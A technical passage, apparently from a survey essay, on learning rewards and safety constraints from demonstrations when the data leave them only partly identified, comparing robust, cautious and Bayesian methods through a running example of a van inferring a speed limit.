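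How much the robust choice helps depends on the loss. If the loss behaves like a distance, the robust choice can at most halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary member of the set. It can help far more in planning. Suppose the evidence shows only that a certain policy is optimal. A reward that makes every policy equally good fits this evidence, so a planner that uses it may pick the worst policy under the true reward. The robust choice is to follow the policy known to be optimal, which loses nothing.

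### Estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more total reward a person would get from one policy than from another. The evidence may include demonstrations that are optimal or close to it, and the person's choices between pairs of trajectories or pairs of policies. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate from recorded trajectories how often each policy visits each state and action, and explore the environments of the demonstrations to learn their dynamics.
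2. Among all rewards that fit the evidence, find the one that gives the smallest difference between the two policies, m, and the one that gives the largest, M.
3. Report (m + M)/2 as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as the largest possible error.

Step 2 is a convex optimisation problem because each piece of evidence limits the possible rewards to a region with a flat or outward-curving boundary. The algorithm solves it by alternately adjusting the reward and a set of multipliers that penalise conflicts with the evidence.

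With high probability, the error is at most the uninformativeness plus a chosen amount ε, and the reported uninformativeness is within ε of the true value. The number of recorded trajectories needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem and in proportion to 1/(ε²ξ²), where ξ is a margin by which at least one reward must satisfy every piece of evidence. Halving ε therefore requires four times as much data. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the estimation error but not the uninformativeness.

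In the experiment, a simulated person called Alice travels along a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it. The algorithm doesn't know that her rewards for them are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. It must use six pieces of evidence to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always moving right to one of always moving left. The true difference is 0.39. The rewards that fit the evidence give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the set could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

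The evidence doesn't show which policy Alice prefers, since the range includes zero. An observer who had to pick one for her would still have a reason to choose moving right, because it could leave her at most 0.62 worse off, compared with 1.02 for moving left. The experiment used the exact policies and dynamics, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test how well it works with limited data.

### What changes when the unknown is a constraint

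Lazzati and Metelli include planning under a constraint among their applications, but they assume the constraint is known and only the reward is uncertain. Several things change when the constraint is uncertain.

Rob-ReL reports a midpoint because its loss is the same for an overestimate as for an underestimate. For the van, the midpoint is a bad choice because the loss from driving 1 km/h over the limit can be over a hundred times the loss from driving 1 km/h under it. The calculation is also harder because a small change in a forbidden region can make a permitted route forbidden, whereas a small change in a reward changes a route's value only slightly. In addition, the set of constraints that fit the demonstrations often has several separate pieces, so the convex methods of step 2 no longer apply directly.

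There may also be no choice that every candidate constraint permits. Suppose a courier needs to leave a park through the north gate or the south gate, and knows only that one of them is closed to couriers. Either route would break the rule under one of the two candidates, so the courier has to risk a violation, stay in the park or find out which gate is closed. Uncertainty about a reward never causes this problem, because some choice is always available, even if it is a poor one.

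Averaging the candidate constraints doesn't help. If each of the two constraints closes a different gate, and using a closed gate has a cost of 1, their average assigns a cost of 1/2 to each gate. The average then closes both gates if the budget is zero and opens both if the budget is 1/2.

If there is also a longer route that avoids both gates, the cautious constraint is to treat both as closed. This constraint lies outside the identified set, since the courier knows that one gate is open. Lazzati and Metelli's result about rewards therefore has a counterpart for constraints. The cautious constraint isn't always outside the set, however. The van's cautious limit of 50, for example, is one of the limits that fit.

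The cautious constraint permits only what every candidate constraint permits, which is also how Lindner and colleagues' convex hull guarantees safety. However, this may leave the system with almost nothing it can do.

### Planning with a belief about the constraint

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* that a robot arm in a cluttered home can seldom find a path that is safe under every candidate constraint. They therefore let the robot take some risk and have it replan as it learns more.

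One method first finds every constraint of a given form that makes the demonstrations locally optimal. When the forbidden regions are made of boxes, it finds the largest range of edge positions that all meet this condition, removes that range from the search, and repeats until no such positions remain. It then places a probability distribution over the constraints it found and looks for a trajectory that has at least a chosen probability of being safe, or one with a low ratio of cost to probability of safety.

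In one simulation, a quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. The single demonstration showed that a measure of control effort was safe up to 97.85, but values from there to 100 might be unsafe. No flight within the time limit was safe under all the candidate constraints. The robot first planned to risk the extra effort and fly above every possible obstacle, with other plans ready in case the effort proved too great. This approach broke an average of 0.54 constraints per flight, compared with 1.30 for a planner that enforced randomly sampled candidates until no feasible plan remained, and 9.10 for one that avoided only what was certainly forbidden.

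In a second simulation, a quadrotor flew through a maze with a sensor that could detect obstacles two metres away. The new method's average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that accepted only paths safe under every candidate constraint and 5.51 for an optimistic planner.

These tests favour the method because Chou and colleagues drew the true constraint uniformly from those that fit, which exactly matches the robot's belief. On a real site, the builder chooses the obstacle's size, so the robot's probabilities may be far off.

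The method can also recover from another kind of error, as it did in a third test, where a robot arm hit a box missing from its model of the shelves. When no single box fitted the data, the method added a second, as Chou and colleagues' 2019 method does, and the arm then reached the goal.

### Does a probability measure ambiguity?

Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal. Bayes' rule then removes the constraints that don't fit and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. For example, the van's driver travels at 50 under every limit from 50 to 80. If the initial probabilities are 90 per cent for a limit of 80 and 10 per cent for 50, they will be the same after one drive and after ten thousand. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes this as a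 general pattern in which the data locate the identified region and the prior distribution determines the probabilities inside it.

Treating all candidates as equally likely isn't neutral either. If all limits from 50 to 80 are equally likely, the chance that 65 is permitted is 50 per cent. We could instead measure the limit by the minimum time it allows per kilometre, which runs from 45 to 72 seconds. If all those times are equally likely, the chance falls to 38 per cent. Nothing in the records favours one scale over the other.

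Other Bayesian methods compute a distribution over constraints and then discard most of it. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers a distribution from demonstrated trajectories. A user can then take the single most probable set of constraints from it, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey. A robot that acts on this set alone is again relying on one candidate.

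In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues let the user choose how cautious the learned constraint should be. They imagine asking many people whether a trajectory is safe. The share who would say yes is uncertain, so they represent it by a Beta distribution, which covers numbers from 0 to 1. A neural network sets the distribution's parameters by comparing the trajectory with each demonstration. At 90 per cent confidence, the method uses the value that the share has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding.

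Suppose the expected share for some trajectory is 0.9. If the evidence is worth about ten observations (a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1), the method uses 0.77. If it is worth about a hundred (parameters 90 and 10), the method uses 0.86. More data therefore loosen the constraint at a given confidence level, and raising that level tightens it.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway tasks. At a confidence level of 70 per cent, the share of trajectories that broke the true constraint fell below 30 per cent for every robot except the pendulum on a cart. For a walking robot at 80 per cent confidence, this share fell below 20 per cent with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and rewards rose with the number of demonstrations. As they raised the confidence level in steps from 30 to 90 per cent, both violations and rewards fell.

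They read these violation rates as support for the confidence levels, but the two measure different things. A confidence of 70 per cent is meant to be the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, whereas a violation rate is how often one policy breaks the constraint on one task. A learned constraint that is too weak only where the policy never goes causes no violations, but even a slight weakness where the policy always goes can cause a violation on every trajectory.

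Subramanian and colleagues say that the Beta distribution represents uncertainty due to limited data. More demonstrations reduce that uncertainty, but not the ambiguity about whether the van may drive at 65. If a network's confidence about 65 rises as records of the same driver accumulate, the increase must come from how the network extrapolates.

We can check whether a reported probability depends on the prior by changing the prior. When the data determine the answer, reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions once there are enough data, so conclusions that still differ must depend on the prior. Robust Bayesian analysis considers all priors at once over the part of the problem that the data can't settle. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies it to models of the oil market and reports the range of medians that different priors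 could produce. The ranges tend to be narrow for the effects of a shock to oil supply, so the prior matters little there. For the van's limit, the range would run all the way from 50 to 80. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) cites a simpler safeguard proposed by Hyungsik Roger Moon and Frank Schorfheide, which is to report the estimated identified set next to the Bayesian result.

Kitagawa and Martinalli build a decision rule on the same division, averaging over what the data can inform and assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose the van follows such a rule with V at −100, and knows the driver's speed only from a speed gun whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 km/h. It would choose about 46 km/h after 10 drives, leaving a margin for measurement error, and about 49.5 after 1,000. More drives would bring it closer to 50 but never above it.

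### When the set is good enough, and when to ask

A system can ignore ambiguity that doesn't affect its decision. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023), data about rewards are sufficient for an application if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that application. For constraints, this means that every candidate must lead to the same act, as when the van's planned speed is 45. The van doesn't need sharp bounds, only an outer region, in Molinari's term, that shows the limit is at least 45.

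Lazzati and Metelli relax this condition by allowing a small loss. In their example, the first action is worth 1 under one possible reward and 1 − Δ under the other, while the second is worth 0 and 1 respectively. The two rewards recommend different actions, so the strict condition fails, but the first action never loses more than Δ. They suggest that an equal mixture of the two actions would be better, but that could lose 0.5. With Δ at 0.1, the best mixture takes the first action 91 per cent of the time and loses at most 0.09. The van's case is similar if its target speed is 52. It can drive at 50 and lose at most 2, whatever the limit is.

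If the unavoidable loss is too large, Lazzati and Metelli see two ways to reduce it. One is to make stronger assumptions, which, as Manski describes, makes the conclusions less credible. Suppose the van operates on the assumption that the limit is at least 70. Its calculated worst-case loss with V at −100 falls from 30 to 10, but if the limit is really 60, it loses 160.

The other way is to gather more evidence, and the van can calculate how much that would help. With V at −100, asking someone whether 65 is allowed cuts the worst-case loss from 30 to 15, whatever the answer. A second question, about the middle of the remaining range, cuts it to 7.5. If the delay from each question adds a loss of 5, the total worst-case loss is 20 after one question, 17.5 after two and 18.75 after three, so the van should ask twice. This calculation assumes that the person knows the limit and answers truthfully,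 and it covers only one trip. A van that uses the road every day has reason to keep asking until it knows the limit exactly.

The new evidence must be able to distinguish between the candidate constraints. Subramanian and colleagues suggest collecting more demonstrations whenever the policy learned at the chosen confidence level earns too little reward. This works if the constraint was too strict because there were too few demonstrations. The van instead needs a demonstration from a driver for whom the limit binds, which is the kind that Qiu and colleagues' method searches for.

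People can also judge behaviour that they would never demonstrate. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from a person's ranking of groups of demonstrations, which may break the constraints to different degrees. Such rankings contain information about behaviour that breaks the constraints, which a law-abiding driver never demonstrates. The van could get similar information by driving at 65 and seeing whether anyone objects, but it would be breaking the limit if the limit is lower than that.
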